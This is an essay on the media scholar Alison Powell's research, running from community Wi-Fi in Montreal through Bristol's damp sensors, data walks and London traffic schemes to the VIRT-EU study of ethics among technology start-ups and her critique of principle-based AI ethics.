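# Alison Powell on justice-centred AI ethics and the JUST AI network

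## Alison Powell's career and her early research on community Wi-Fi

Alison Powell is a media and communications scholar at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who studies how people build, govern and live with digital technology. She argues that lists of ethical principles for artificial intelligence leave out justice, meaning the question of who gains power from a system and who bears its harms. She thinks researchers should study ethics, and try to change it, where people make and use technology. From 2019 to 2023 she directed JUST AI, a British research network on the ethics of data and AI.

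Powell produced new media for film and television before she became an academic. According to LSE, she has a first degree in Canadian literature and a 2008 doctorate in communication studies from Concordia University in Montreal, and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Oxford Internet Institute. She joined LSE in 2010 and directs its master's programme in Data and Society, which took its first students in autumn 2015. The programme teaches students to think about data more than to process it. In *Five Minutes with Alison Powell on what data means*, Powell told Williams (2016) that she liked to imagine it was training "data ethicists and data governors".

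A few terms recur in Powell's work and in the debates around it. Principle-based AI ethics tries to guide AI by general principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, which companies, governments or expert groups usually issue. A bank practises it when it pledges to use only "fair" lending software but leaves open who decides what is fair. Technosolutionism treats a social or political problem as one that a new technology can solve. In *Women in P2P*, an interview with O'Dwyer for the P2P Foundation's blog, Powell gave the example of Consume, an early London wireless project whose activists hoped that a computer network without a centre would serve as a model for a city without hierarchies.

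Datafication turns activities, places and people into digital data used to make decisions. In an LSE blog post about her 2021 book *Undoing Optimization*, Powell gives the common example of cities collecting data from vehicles and commuters to run their transport systems. Data justice is research and activism that judges such systems by how they distribute power, visibility and harm among social groups. It would start, for instance, from the evidence Powell mentioned to Williams that poor people endure more surveillance than rich people. Epistemic justice means treating people fairly as sources of knowledge, so that their experience counts as evidence. A hospital would fail at this if it accepted a start-up's usage figures but ignored what its nurses report. Powell's recent research on start-ups in Britain's National Health Service concerns such conflicts over what evidence means and who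 can supply it.

Her first research subject was much smaller than AI. It was free wireless internet in Canadian cafés, and the people who gave it away.

### How volunteers shared a connection

Wi-Fi carries data by radio over short distances, on frequencies that anyone may use without a licence. A single broadband connection can serve everyone nearby who has a suitable device. Powell and Shade (2006), in *Going Wi-Fi in Canada*, describe three ways to arrange such a network. A hotspot broadcasts one connection up to about 300 metres. In a hub-and-spoke system, a powerful antenna sends the signal to many separate sites. In a mesh, devices also pass data to one another, so neighbours can communicate even without the wider internet.

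Most Canadian volunteer groups chose hotspots, the simplest of the three. The most successful was Île Sans Fil ("wireless island"), which a handful of Montrealers founded in 2003. Its members loaded commercial routers with their own open-source program, WiFiDog, and supplied them at wholesale cost to cafés, libraries and community centres that already paid for broadband. Volunteers installed and maintained the router for a donation of fifty dollars a year. In return, the host signed a "social contract" promising never to charge for access.

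Users registered with an e-mail address and then saw a portal page, different at each location, before they reached the rest of the internet. The page could show local news, photographs, artworks and the screen names of others logged in at the same spot. One artwork was a novella that grew by a sentence with every login. Each hotspot belonged to a different character, so people who moved around the city read the story from several points of view.

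The volunteers placed much of their political hope in this page. Powell (2008), in *WiFi publics*, reports that they wanted to "get people out of their basements" and turn cafés into "third spaces", the sociologist Ray Oldenburg's term for sociable places other than home and work. They also imagined each hotspot as a small neighbourhood medium where residents could publish for themselves. One founder called the project "hacking the built city". By 2007 the group had 150 hotspots and more than 40,000 registered users, so it had succeeded in spreading free Wi-Fi.

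### Whom the network served

Powell was a member of Île Sans Fil and also researched it. Between 2004 and 2007 she attended its meetings, wrote on its mailing list and interviewed ten of its core members twice. She also briefly interviewed about twenty users and ran two surveys. The first, on paper in 2004, received 56 responses, mostly from volunteers, so it is weak evidence about anyone else. The second, held online in early 2006 and linked from the portal page, received 370 responses.

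Those 370 were much like the volunteers, most of whom were white men under 40 with post-secondary education. Forty-eight per cent of respondents were between 25 and 34, and 67 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. This was partly because using a hotspot required a laptop or similar device, and Powell and Shade counted only two locations that provided desktop computers. Everyone who answered a questionnaire at nine hotspots in April 2005 already had internet access somewhere else. Broadband was available to 86 per cent of Canadians by 2003, so a free hotspot in a downtown café was mostly a convenience for freelancers and students. Café owners liked them, and one remarked that a customer with a laptop has a little more money to spend.

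The portal page also failed to do what its designers intended. The users Powell interviewed described it as an obstacle between them and their e-mail. Most ignored the personal profiles, and some disliked the idea of showing information about themselves to strangers. One man used the list of names to estimate how much bandwidth was left, and avoided places where too many people were online. None of the interviewees had ever been to one of the group's meetings. Yet in an earlier survey, two thirds of users had said they would like to see local news at hotspots. People's behaviour is the better guide here, but the local-news feature was still undeveloped at the time of the survey, and they may later have ignored it because it offered too little, not because they disliked the idea.

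Powell explains the outcome by distinguishing two "publics", groups that form as people talk about shared concerns. The "geek-public" consisted of the volunteers. She calls it recursive, a term from the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, because its members built the thing through which they met. They improved the router software, argued about the improvements online and over beer in cafés with hotspots, and became a closer group by doing so. The "community-public" was to consist of local residents who would use the portal pages to discuss their neighbourhoods, but it never formed. Unlike a spoken argument, which anybody can join, one that proceeds by writing code is open to few people. Even artists who worked with the group felt this barrier. A former member of its administrative council told Powell that the people with artistic projects "were always outsiders".

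The evidence for this account is strong on the volunteers and thinner on everyone else. Both surveys reached only people who used the network and chose to answer, and Powell did not interview residents who had never logged in, whose absence matters most to her argument. She acknowledges that her fieldwork has the shortcomings of a participant's view. She liked the volunteers and had hoped they would succeed, so she was probably biased in their favour, which makes her critical findings easier to trust.

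Funding also complicates the explanation. Powell and Shade point out that Canadian programmes supported technologies for the market or services with an explicit social purpose, and free software for cafés was neither. The one major source of public funding was a partnership with an arts research project. A group with few paid resources and tired volunteers had good reason to keep the routers running and postpone the neighbourhood news, whatever its members preferred.

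### A city builds its own network

*Metaphors, models and communicative spaces* (Powell, 2011) compares Montreal with Fredericton, the small capital of New Brunswick, where the local government provided free Wi-Fi. Powell spent a month there in 2007 interviewing officials, business owners and users. Fredericton's telephone companies had refused to rent or sell the city the fibre-optic capacity it wanted, so the city set up its own telecommunications company. The city obtained a licence that obliged the dominant operator to carry municipal cable on its poles, and used the spare capacity for the Wi-Fi service, called the Fred-eZone.

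Officials there compared Wi-Fi to the water supply, or called it an "information super-sidewalk" that the council provides and residents can use as long as they obey the bylaws. They did not talk about hacking the city. Nobody asked residents whether they needed the network or how it should work. The designers opened a web forum where users could comment and suggest new areas to cover, but it did not last.

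In 2006 Powell and Shade called the Fred-eZone perhaps one of Canada's most successful municipal schemes. Powell later judged it less favourably. Expansion had stopped around 2006, the main users were visitors to hotels and the airport, and none of the technology firms she interviewed could give an example of a business using the service. The firms valued it as a sign that the council supported them. By contrast, Île Sans Fil made it cheaper for small businesses to offer free Wi-Fi, and Powell credits it with almost eliminating the market for paid Wi-Fi in Montreal's public places. It also gave more than a hundred volunteers some experience of running infrastructure, which Fredericton's residents never had.

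Both networks, however, chiefly served people who were already well connected. Two cases cannot establish how much the form of organisation matters, especially when the cities differ so much in size and both networks relied on hotspots. They are still evidence against assuming that a network will serve the wider public because citizens built it. Powell mentions a similar narrowing of volunteers' interests in Toronto and in Austin, Texas, where other researchers did the fieldwork.

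Montreal's approach eventually moved somewhat closer to Fredericton's. In 2007 the group began negotiating a partnership under which the city would pay for a full-time manager and the volunteers would expand the network to 400 hotspots, some of them in parks and public squares. Portal pages on city property would display municipal services and events. Powell saw this as both recognition and a loss, because official information would replace the volunteers' experiments. By then, more engineers and fewer artists were already joining the group. In September 2010 the city's hotspots had been promised but not yet delivered.

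### From open software to open hardware

The software on those Montreal routers was open source, and Powell's next research examined the claim that such openness makes production more democratic. Free-software licences let anyone run, study, change and share a program. The best known, the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Open-source licences often omit that requirement, which helped large companies adopt open-source development and draw on the unpaid work of outside programmers.

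From 2009 to 2011 Powell followed the Open Hardware and Design Alliance (OHANDA), whose members rewrote the software freedoms to open up the design of physical devices. Powell (2012) describes their plan in *Democratizing production through open source knowledge*. A designer would accept a sharing licence, register the design to receive a tracking number, and print that number and a logo on the product. Anyone with the product could then look up the plans online, alter them and register the result.

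The comparison with software failed when it came to manufacturing. Copying code costs almost nothing, whereas each copy of a circuit board needs parts and tools. The law also differs, because copyright protects the drawings of a device but generally not the device itself, which falls under patents. Hobbyists were already sharing designs through magazines and personal contacts, so they had little need for OHANDA's procedure. Powell calls the result "shallow democratization", in which more people could take part in design but a few large firms with proprietary plans still dominated mass production.

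One of OHANDA's first registered products was a line of cooking stoves by N. Sai Bhaskar Reddy for places with few resources. People could make the stoves from scrap sheet metal, and the plans were available on paper. The cheap material and paper plans probably did more than the licence to make the stoves accessible to people without technical training.

Powell found a more encouraging case at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which wrote an open hardware licence and invited the public to help revise it. In *Open culture and innovation* (Powell, 2015), she analysed 480 messages sent to the project's mailing list between January 2012 and June 2014. Outsiders had real influence on the licence, and after long discussion CERN removed a clause that asked anyone who modified a design to send the changes back to its original licensor. But participants also relied on the laboratory's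 standing, and one asked it to use its "muscle" to have another website offer the licence. The participants were hardware developers, entrepreneurs and lawyers who argued about patents and copyright in detail. Much as in Montreal, openness had moved some authority from an institution to people with the expertise to use it.

Powell complained to O'Dwyer that activists let the description of a network stand in for the social relationships needed to make it work, and she urged them to join forces with community organisers, who know more about building trust. She kept the idea in her later research that people build their political aims into technology, which then changes how they live and work together. Île Sans Fil's members, for example, built their wish for a more sociable city into a login page. Their work made them recognised experts, with whom the city government wanted to negotiate. And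 because radio signals pass through walls, many of their users seem to have connected from nearby homes and offices without entering the café.

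## Civic action in data-driven cities: damp sensors, traffic schemes and data walks

In *Undoing optimization*, Powell (2021) traces the history of city technology, starting with community Wi-Fi. She divides this history into three layers: networks, data and sensing. Each layer builds on the one before and, she argues, came with its own idea of a good citizen.

Policies to promote networks in the late 1990s were based on the idea of a connected individual who would deal with the city online and buy internet access. When data systems followed, the good citizen became someone who kept using the transport app, which supplied the records planners used to adjust the service. Another kind of data citizen belongs to a group that audits government figures to hold officials to account. Sensors introduced a citizen who monitors the surroundings and logs the readings. People did not always keep to these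 roles. The Wi-Fi volunteers, for example, treated internet access as a political project as well as something to buy.

Powell calls the prevailing approach optimization, meaning that a city collects data and uses it to make services more efficient. Under this approach, the most useful thing residents can do is supply data. Officials then tend to base decisions on whatever data they have, favour outcomes that are easy to produce, and give less weight to things that are hard to count. Powell contrasts the problems people report on the website FixMyStreet, such as potholes, with the long-term value of libraries and community centres. A library can count its loans and visits, but those numbers leave out much of what people go there for. Even citizen auditors can add to the problem, because their demand for measurable results gives a council arguments for cutting what it cannot measure.

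Her alternative starts from friction, a term she takes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who described how tense encounters between people can produce new relationships. Powell applies it to disagreements, gaps and errors around data. She treats these as openings for politics because they lead people to ask for whom a system is "not optimal", whereas engineers usually treat them as faults to remove. Her main example is a project to measure damp in people's homes.

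### Frogs in damp houses

Knowle West Media Centre, an arts charity in Bristol, ran the pilot between November 2015 and August 2016. Balestrini, who helped to develop the method and also studied it, gives the most detailed account in *A City in Common* (2017). Staff and two artists spent about four months asking residents what troubled them, in places such as tattoo parlours, bingo halls and nail bars. They then narrowed the list by asking whether enough people cared about an issue, whether a prototype could make a real difference, and whether sensors and open data could help. Because of the last question, the choice of problems depended partly on the available technology, a tendency Powell criticises.

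Damp soon attracted more interest than the other two shortlisted issues, the use of high streets and the link between wildlife and health. Residents said that landlords and local authorities often ignored it. Acorn, a campaigning group, wanted evidence of the scale of the problem and of whether it affected other homes with the same landlord. Knowle West Media Centre's *Damp Homes* (2018) puts the share of affected homes in Bristol at over 30 per cent and presents this as a finding from the early conversations. Such conversations, held in hairdressers and chip shops, can show that people worry about damp but not how many homes have it.

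Volunteers built five sensors in frog-shaped cases and called them Frogboxes. A small Raspberry Pi computer inside each one recorded temperature and humidity every five minutes. Each Frogbox sat on a cardboard lily pad, on which the household noted showers, cooking and drying laundry. The readings and notes were supposed to help distinguish condensation from a structural fault. The difference matters to tenants, who can reduce condensation by opening a window but need the landlord to repair a wall.

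Five households with severe damp tried the frog sensors for two weeks. One device stopped early, and the volunteers suspected that children had got it wet. Some residents learned that opening the bathroom window just after a shower worked as well as keeping it open during the shower. An unemployed man who could not afford heating also received an ordinary electricity meter. He found that his bill did not match his consumption, confronted the company and got a refund. The refund is the most concrete benefit Balestrini reports, though it was probably due more to the meter than to the frog sensor.

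According to the organisers' booklet, *The Bristol Approach in action*, the trial took place in June and July. Damp is usually worst in winter, so two summer weeks in five homes reveal little about it. The pilot is better evidence about participation, since Balestrini counts 45 events and more than 700 participants. She lists tools, skills, partnerships and data among its achievements, but not drier homes. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, described the project while it was still running and thought it too early to measure the full impact.

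### A commons and a missing inspector

The organisers wanted the sensors and their data to form a "city commons", a pool of resources that a community manages for shared benefit. Participants agreed to use open-source tools and to publish the data, anonymising any reports that gave a location. They were more comfortable with a non-profit holding the data than with the council holding it. Each household signed an agreement that participants had drafted together. Accounts differ on how much participants worried about privacy. Balestrini found that they cared less about where their data went than about getting rid of the damp, but according to Knowle West Media Centre's *Damp Homes* web page, where the data went mattered a lot to them.

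Disputes began during the design work. Some enthusiasts for Arduino, another make of hobbyist circuit board, left a workshop when the group chose Raspberry Pi. A few people did most of the building, much as in Montreal. Then a housing association asked to buy Frogboxes, and the volunteer who had led their construction decided to start a business. Others had given their time to what they understood to be a shared resource, so it was unclear who owned the prototype. The group supported the business on condition that the technology remained open source, and began negotiating how its data could enter the commons.

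Powell reports that residents also disagreed about how to interpret the readings. Such disagreements can have financial consequences, because a humid room may be due to a tenant's habits or a landlord's neglect.

Bristol City Council helped by giving a small grant, releasing ten years of damp reports and mediating between some residents and landlords. But Powell found that it struggled to act on the new data in its own housing, because it no longer employed a damp inspector. She sees this as an example of what friction can achieve, since an argument about data had revealed that the job was missing. Meanwhile, a local charity trained 16 residents as "community damp-busters". These volunteers did part of an inspector's work, recognising different kinds of damp and advising their neighbours, but they could not order repairs.

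Powell places the pilot in West Knowle, but Balestrini and the booklet put the test homes in east Bristol. The project was too small to change the condition of the city's housing. In *Bristol City Council 00HB regulatory judgement* (2024), the housing regulator reported more than 1,900 open damp and mould cases, over 200 of them more than a year overdue. The council had little confidence in its own damp figures, and over 80 per cent of its surveys of homes were more than five years old. The backlog supports Powell's point that collecting readings is no substitute for people who can act on them. But the council also knew too little about the homes it owned, which is a difficulty for her preference for less data.

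### How little data is enough?

That preference takes the form of a proposed right to "minimum viable datafication". Services would have to collect less data by design and remain workable over time and in different settings. Powell illustrates the idea with Connected Seeds, a project by Queen Mary University of London and Spitalfields City Farm. Its "seed guardians", many of whom came from other countries, grew plants in and around the farm while sensors recorded the conditions. The readings were patchy and sometimes wrong, and the growers' stories explained far more. The team put the stories in a seed library that opens like a giant book and lends out seeds.

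Gaps in the data did little harm there, because nobody needed a reading to get a repair, but they could do more harm in housing. Bristol City Council's *Damp and mould policy for council tenants* now aims for "proactive, data-led maintenance". *(IoT) Sensors for Damp and Mould* (2025), an evaluation by LOTI, a body that helps London's councils use technology, reports that remote monitoring reduced unnecessary inspections and repeat visits. It also projects significant savings, though the figures are preliminary.

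A council applying Powell's principle to such a scheme would first ask which decision the readings should inform. If mould is growing beneath a leaking gutter, the council needs a builder, not a sensor. If the cause is disputed, a few weeks of readings may help settle it, and the council can then remove the sensor and delete the readings. Monitoring every home permanently would need a much stronger justification, because humidity readings also give clues about when people are in and what they are doing.

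The Frogbox came close to this standard, partly by accident. The volunteers stored the readings in the box because they could not assume every household had internet access. But they soon began work on a version that would send data to an online platform.

In her blog post about the book, Powell does not say who would set the minimum. The Bristol case suggests this would be the hard part. Acorn wanted more data about landlords, while tenants might reasonably want to reveal less about themselves. A general limit on data collection could therefore protect a negligent landlord. Giving residents a right against the organisations that serve them would avoid some of this difficulty and is closer to Powell's wording.

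### Looking for data on foot

Powell also developed the data walk, a way for people without technical training to discuss what data is and who controls it. A group goes out to look for data and data infrastructure, then compares what its members noticed. She told Masson and van Es in *Alison Powell on Data Walking* that she first used the idea in teaching, to show students that observers create data as well as find it. She modelled the walks on the design researcher Laura Forlano's "flashmob ethnography", in which small teams study an unfamiliar area, and on Adam Greenfield and Nurri Kim's walks to look for networked technology in cities.

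A data walk begins indoors, where participants choose a "matter of concern", such as surveillance or discrimination, and discuss what might count as data about it. They then divide into teams of four or five, in which everyone has a job. A navigator chooses the route, a photographer takes pictures of whatever the team considers data, a map-maker marks the path, a note-taker writes down observations and a collector brings back an object. After about 45 minutes the teams return and tell one another what they found, and Powell often asks them to make something from their findings. Others have used the method at an open-data conference in Accra, for public consultation in Rotterdam and in university teaching in Texas. JUST AI later held a walk about climate data.

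Ella McPherson describes a data walk that Powell led in Cambridge with Alex Taylor of Microsoft Research. Academics, residents and government staff set out in three groups from Microsoft's building. The bicycle racks outside were half empty, and a sign warned that unauthorised bicycles would be removed. Several people who had cycled there admitted that they had avoided the racks in case some invisible system was watching. Later they questioned a parking officer, who explained that an app gave him number plates and expiry times but that he still had to walk round and check the cars. He also reviewed camera footage of bus lanes, and did not ticket drivers who had moved over for an ambulance.

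Many in another group thought a new housing development contained little data, but one member pointed out that a botanist would find plenty in the fallen leaves on the pavement. When the groups met again, participants discussed how the development's uniform buildings revealed less about their residents than older houses did, and wondered whether privacy came with privilege.

The walk produced good questions and some evidence of how people behave when they suspect surveillance, but it could not establish what data anyone was collecting. Nobody found a monitoring system at the bicycle racks, and the most reliable information came from asking a man about his job. The walkers had also chosen to attend an event about data ethics, so their reactions may not be typical of people who use those streets.

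In *Data Walking for Critical Data Studies*, Masson, van Es and Wieringa (2020) compared Powell's method with three others used in teaching. On the Centre for BOLD Cities' walks in Rotterdam, organisers plan the route and question participants about the data they pass. David Hunter's walkers gather data and turn it into graphics. Malte Ziewitz's walkers follow a rule for choosing their route and revise the rule as problems arise. Masson and colleagues judged Powell's and Ziewitz's versions the closest to critical data studies, a field concerned with the power and ethics of data. They said Powell's walks give participants more control than the Rotterdam walks, where the researchers watching gain much of the insight. They compared the walks' design and aims but did not test what anyone had learned.

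### When friction hardens

People on a data walk choose a concern together and discuss it face to face, as people did in the Bristol pilot. Powell's later research on traffic schemes in London concerns people who could do neither. A low-traffic neighbourhood uses bollards, planters or cameras to keep through traffic off residential streets, but drivers can still reach every address. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, several inner London councils introduced such schemes as experiments, drawing on data about traffic, air quality and climate. They consulted residents after the temporary measures were in place.

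In *Objectivity vs affect*, Powell (2024) studied a private Facebook group over two years. The group presented itself as a supportive space for working-class people critical of the traffic schemes. According to LSE's *How can policymakers rebuild consensus for action on climate change?*, it formed in response to a consultation in one central London borough, among residents who did not expect the council to hear their opposition.

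Members came to associate numerical data with inequality and with an elite that excluded them. They also described their own posts as data, which Powell calls "vernacular data". She found that over time their strong statements of feeling began to support conspiratorial content, while right-wing media gave similar stories wider legitimacy. She describes this as affective polarization, in which feelings about the other side deepen a political difference until opponents seem less than human.

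This led Powell, in *Data-based frictions in civic action* (2024), to qualify her book's argument that room for friction might make citizens' involvement deeper or more legitimate. The London case convinced her that friction also depends on how people feel and whether anyone listens. She concludes that strong feelings turn into animosity when they have no recognised place.

In *Unintended Consequences of Data-driven public participation*, Powell sets out what productive dissent requires. She draws on the idea of "agonistic data practices", which use data to challenge the dominant interpretation and can serve democracy only under certain conditions. Together, her papers suggest that a consultation should allow more than narrow, prescribed answers, leave room for dissent, and treat strong negative feelings as legitimate. It should not automatically rank calculable evidence above lived experience.

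Her study is good evidence of how the group's members came to talk about data, but weaker evidence that the consultation made them more extreme. The group attracted people who already opposed the schemes, the pandemic was a tense time, and newspapers encouraged the quarrel. A comparison with a borough that consulted differently would help separate these causes.

In other research at LSE, frequent drivers in London were open to limits on car use when they could deliberate about them, and agreement became possible once the link between their own driving and congestion was clear. The comparison is only partial, because discussing a fair allowance for car use is easier than accepting a barrier at the end of one's street. Still, information about traffic seems to have helped these drivers agree, so data need not divide people if they also have time to talk.

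Transport researchers have taken up Powell's account of the conflict but continue to defend measurement. Verlinghieri, Larrington-Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Can mixed-methods help us better understand congestion on Low Traffic Neighbourhood boundary roads?*, cite her on how evidence itself became disputed. The London studies they review found that residents of the schemes walked and cycled more and owned or used cars less. Road injuries fell inside the areas, with no sign that they had moved elsewhere. Opponents' main complaint was that traffic moved to the surrounding "boundary roads". Monitoring data from 46 schemes showed no systematic change on these roads, with traffic rising on about half and falling on the other half. Many residents who said their road had become busier may therefore have been right, even though the average barely changed.

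Those studies also measured traffic volume, and none had focused on congestion. Verlinghieri and colleagues therefore compared journey times around one inner London scheme with what residents told them in interviews. The residents' accounts differed from the journey times, partly because of what people could see from where they lived and partly because of how public debate had framed the issue. None of the interviewed residents mentioned the growing number of vehicles when discussing congestion, although the UK total has more than doubled in 30 years.

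Verlinghieri and colleagues want evaluations to use both perceptions and measurements, but warn that giving perceptions more weight than measurements can create its own injustices. The most vocal residents may not represent the others. In a large UK survey in August 2021, 53 per cent of respondents supported low-traffic neighbourhoods and 27 per cent opposed them. A council could still take the objectors seriously by measuring traffic on the roads they name and publishing every result, including any increases in traffic.

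## Ethics among technology developers: the VIRT-EU project and the case against principles

In 2019, companies and governments published dozens of documents setting out ethical principles for the people who build data systems. In a 2020 blog post, written as she began to set up JUST AI, Powell called 2019 "the Year of the AI Ethics Framework" and argued against producing more of them.

Powell wrote that the frameworks promised to help corporations do the right thing, yet the digital world was still full of inequality. She thought the focus on high-level principles squeezed out social, economic and racial justice, along with questions about the common good. For instance, an employer can check that its hiring software scores men and women equally without asking whether applicants should have any say in how it judges them. Powell wanted researchers to study ethics as a practice instead. They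 would look at what people do when an ethical question comes up at work, how power limits them, and how both might change. Her stated goal was *eudaimonia*, the Greek philosophers' word for human flourishing, which she extended to other living things because of the climate emergency.

Part of this argument is weak, because inequality was bound to outlast a year of new documents, and its persistence is weak evidence about whether principles work. Most of the frameworks also mention justice. Connected by Data's *jeni weeknotes* (2023) quotes the eight themes that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found in them, which include accountability, human control, and "fairness and non-discrimination". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines in 2019 and found justice or fairness in 68, though mostly discussed in terms of preventing bias. That supports a narrower version of Powell's complaint,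 that the frameworks address whether a system treats people alike but seldom address who should control it.

### What principles are good for

In *The role and limits of principles in AI ethics* (2019), Whittlestone and colleagues defended principles as a way to condense complicated ethical considerations into a form that both developers and users can understand. They accepted that principles are too broad to settle hard cases, and wanted the field to study the conflicts that arise when people apply them. On this view, a list of principles is a starting point that gives engineers, lawyers and patients the same words for a complaint, and gives auditors something to check a system against.

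Principles can also become law. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 cites seven principles that an expert group published in 2019, and the act turns some of them, such as human oversight and transparency, into legal duties for makers of high-risk systems. This is good evidence that principles are not only public relations, but it does not fully answer Powell. Somebody still has to decide which systems count as high-risk and what oversight requires, and the people most exposed to harm have little part in those decisions.

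Powell examined one popular principle, explainability, in the project Understanding Automated Decisions with Projects by IF, a London design studio. The studio built prototype screens to explain how Flock, a start-up selling insurance for drone flights, assessed the risk of a flight. Such screens can show customers which factors affected a decision, but they don't address whether software should make it. In *Explanations as governance?* (2021), Powell warned that explanations can reassure the experts who give and receive them. Institutions may then rely more on automated systems, while nobody takes responsibility for understanding the social context or defining the public interest.

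### Two years among start-ups

Much of the evidence behind Powell's preference for studying practice comes from VIRT-EU (Values and Ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in Europe), an EU-funded project that ran for three years from January 2017. It studied developers of the "internet of things", meaning objects with sensors and a network connection, such as fitness trackers and robot vacuum cleaners. Irina Shklovski of the IT University of Copenhagen coordinated the project, and Powell led the LSE team. The other partners were Uppsala University, the Polytechnic University of Turin, the Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design and the Open Rights Group, a British campaigning organisation.

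The researchers concentrated on start-ups, which have few staff or lawyers to spare for ethical assessments and work under the expectation that most will fail within two years of launch. Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin (2019), in *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things*, report more than 100 fieldwork visits to meetups, trade shows, workshops and a start-up training programme, and list London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade as their sites. According to Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues (2019), in *Final Report*, the team chose London and Amsterdam for its most intensive fieldwork, while distance and budget limited Barcelona to initial visits.

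Many developers told the researchers that ethics mattered but could not find a way to act on it. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues describe three positions people took: the Disengaged, the Pragmatist and the Idealist. These are responses to a situation, so the same person could move from one to another.

Disengaged developers put ethics off because they were short of time and money. A co-founder of a company making connected sportswear said she would like to think about it, "but investors do not care about ethics, they care about actual products". Others assumed they could release a product early and repair any harm later. Shklovski and colleagues report that London's main internet-of-things meetup had made ethics its topic only once in about ten years and nearly 90 events, and that the speakers that time were from VIRT-EU.

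Pragmatists took up ethics when it served the business. Some hoped to win customers' trust, and others wanted to limit their legal liability. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force in May 2018, several companies at a London showcase said they had removed all identifying information from their data. One developer said this meant his firm didn't have to "do ethics". The head of another company, which sold solar-powered batteries to poor rural communities, cited the United Nations' development goals in his advertising. He told the researchers that his motive was profit and that helping the poor was a by-product.

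Idealists wanted to change how the industry worked, and some turned down business to do so. A woman who had developed a wearable device for people with speech difficulties refused to let the entertainment industry use it. The owner of an Amsterdam design studio kept facial recognition out of his products even though clients found it "cool". These are the study's clearest cases of ethical views affecting a product, and both people ran their own companies.

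The researchers also watched practitioners try to write their own principles for the Open IoT Trust Mark, a planned label for devices that met ethical standards on matters such as personal data and sustainable materials. At five workshops over two years, software developers, mostly white men, outnumbered everyone else and spoke loudest. They argued that businesses would ignore any principle they could not easily apply, and voted for a checklist of specific actions. The group eventually replaced its whole privacy section with the principles of the GDPR. Certification also proved too expensive for a project that relied on volunteers, so the label became a free online self-assessment.

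This case complicates Powell's contrast between principles and practice, because practitioners were the ones who narrowed the mark's broad original aims. Defenders of principles can also point out that the GDPR made companies protect people's data, which years of meetups had not achieved. Powell can point out that it gave developers a reason to think the ethical questions ended there.

In *Peril v. Promise*, Ustek-Spilda, Powell and colleagues (2019) describe three things developers said would make connected devices more ethical. Some expected the technology to solve its own problems as it matured, some wanted more regulation, and others relied on conscientious developers and consumers. The paper argues that all three approaches put off the decision or hand it to somebody else. That seems too harsh on those who wanted regulation. A small company that pays for better security while its competitors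 do not may go out of business, and a law that binds all of them removes that risk.

Most of this evidence consists of conversations and field notes that the researchers sorted into their own categories, so it cannot show how common each position was. The project's social media analysis offers a partial check. Starting from 103 Twitter accounts that the fieldworkers considered important, the team tested whether people who discussed ethics were more likely to follow one another. They were not. Only living near each other made a connection more likely, and the effect was small. Following someone on Twitter is a poor measure of moral concern, but the result fits the fieldworkers' impression that ethics did little to bring developers together.

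### The ethics of a talking teddy bear

The team combined three ethical theories to help developers think about such decisions. It demonstrated them with Bear & Co., an invented company whose teddy bear plays voice messages that parents send from their phones. The company might have to decide whether to store those messages on its servers.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is concerned with character and judgement. A developer applying it would consider what an honest and sensible developer would do. Such a developer would probably tell parents plainly what the company keeps, and she would not keep recordings merely because they might be worth money one day. This would take some resolve, because many developers in the study thought any data might become valuable later.

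The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, concerns what people are actually able to do. The developer may want to delete the messages but have no authority over the servers. Parents may have a legal right to refuse storage, but they have little real choice if the bear stops working when they refuse. Shklovski and colleagues point out that developers both work under constraints and create them for the people who use their products.

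Care ethics starts from the fact that people depend on one another. A small child may confide in the bear but cannot judge what happens to the recording. A nanny or grandparent in the room may be overheard without knowing it. Somebody also has to keep the bear secure for as long as the child plays with it, even if the company has moved on to another product. The theories can lead to different conclusions, since stored messages might comfort a child whose parent is away for months but also expose the family to a data breach.

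Visitors tried the simulation at an arts festival in Linz in 2018 and a computing conference in Glasgow in 2019, with more than 100 people at each. They began by stating their values, as virtue ethics suggests. They then worked through dilemmas accompanied by stories from other people's points of view, which represented care ethics. Each dilemma allowed only two answers, because the designers wanted players to feel how little freedom an employee may have. At the end of the "workday", players received a printed receipt comparing their decisions with their stated values.

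### Tools without a changed product

The team reviewed more than 70 existing ethics tools before finishing its own. Few dealt with conflicts between values, and most didn't account for differences in power among their users. The team tried to improve on them. One of its tools was a questionnaire called the Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment, which adds ethical and social questions to the usual ones about data protection. Another was the Ethical Stack, a website on which a product team maps the parts of its product, says which values each part should serve, and answers questions designed to expose contradictions. If a product team says it cares about dignity but its device monitors people in bathrooms, the website points out the conflict. On an accompanying worksheet, the product team imagines what would happen if everyone in the world owned the product.

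Early tests gave mixed results. People who tried the questionnaire found it too technical and abstract, so the Open Rights Group simplified it and put a shorter version online. Six entrants in a design competition tested a tool for agreeing on a team's values. They found it interesting but slow, and did not expect it to help throughout a product's development. Workshops went better when a member of the project led the discussion, which is a drawback for tools that companies are supposed to use on their own.

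These tests recorded what people thought of the tools. They did not follow products afterwards, so they are no evidence that the tools changed any product's design. In *The ethics of designing smart devices*, the European Commission's research news service, CORDIS, called the toolkit "the new standard" for discussing ethics with developers, but gave no figures on its use. The researchers were more modest. Halfway through the project, they had chosen to spend their limited money on research instead of publicity, knowing they would finish with prototypes. They feared that a simpler tool would join the "veritable graveyard" of ethics tools that nobody used.

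### Good people and impatient investors

The sportswear founder's difficulty was with her investors, so a better tool would not have helped her much. Powell had anticipated this problem in her 2020 post, where she asked whether "virtuous self-improvement" could influence technology at all in a world of powerful companies and venture capital.

Powell, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues took up the question in *Addressing ethical gaps in ‘Technology for Good’*, a 2022 article based on the same fieldwork. They examined start-ups that claimed a social purpose, where personal virtue should have had the best chance of prevailing over commercial pressure. Yet an interface designer told the researchers that marketing managers "interrupted" designers' ethical intentions because they wanted more customer data and more time spent on the app. At a training programme for such start-ups, a presenter listed some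 suitable principles and told founders without any that "you can fake the ones here". The programme taught founders how to pitch to investors but gave them little help with the ethical risks of their products.

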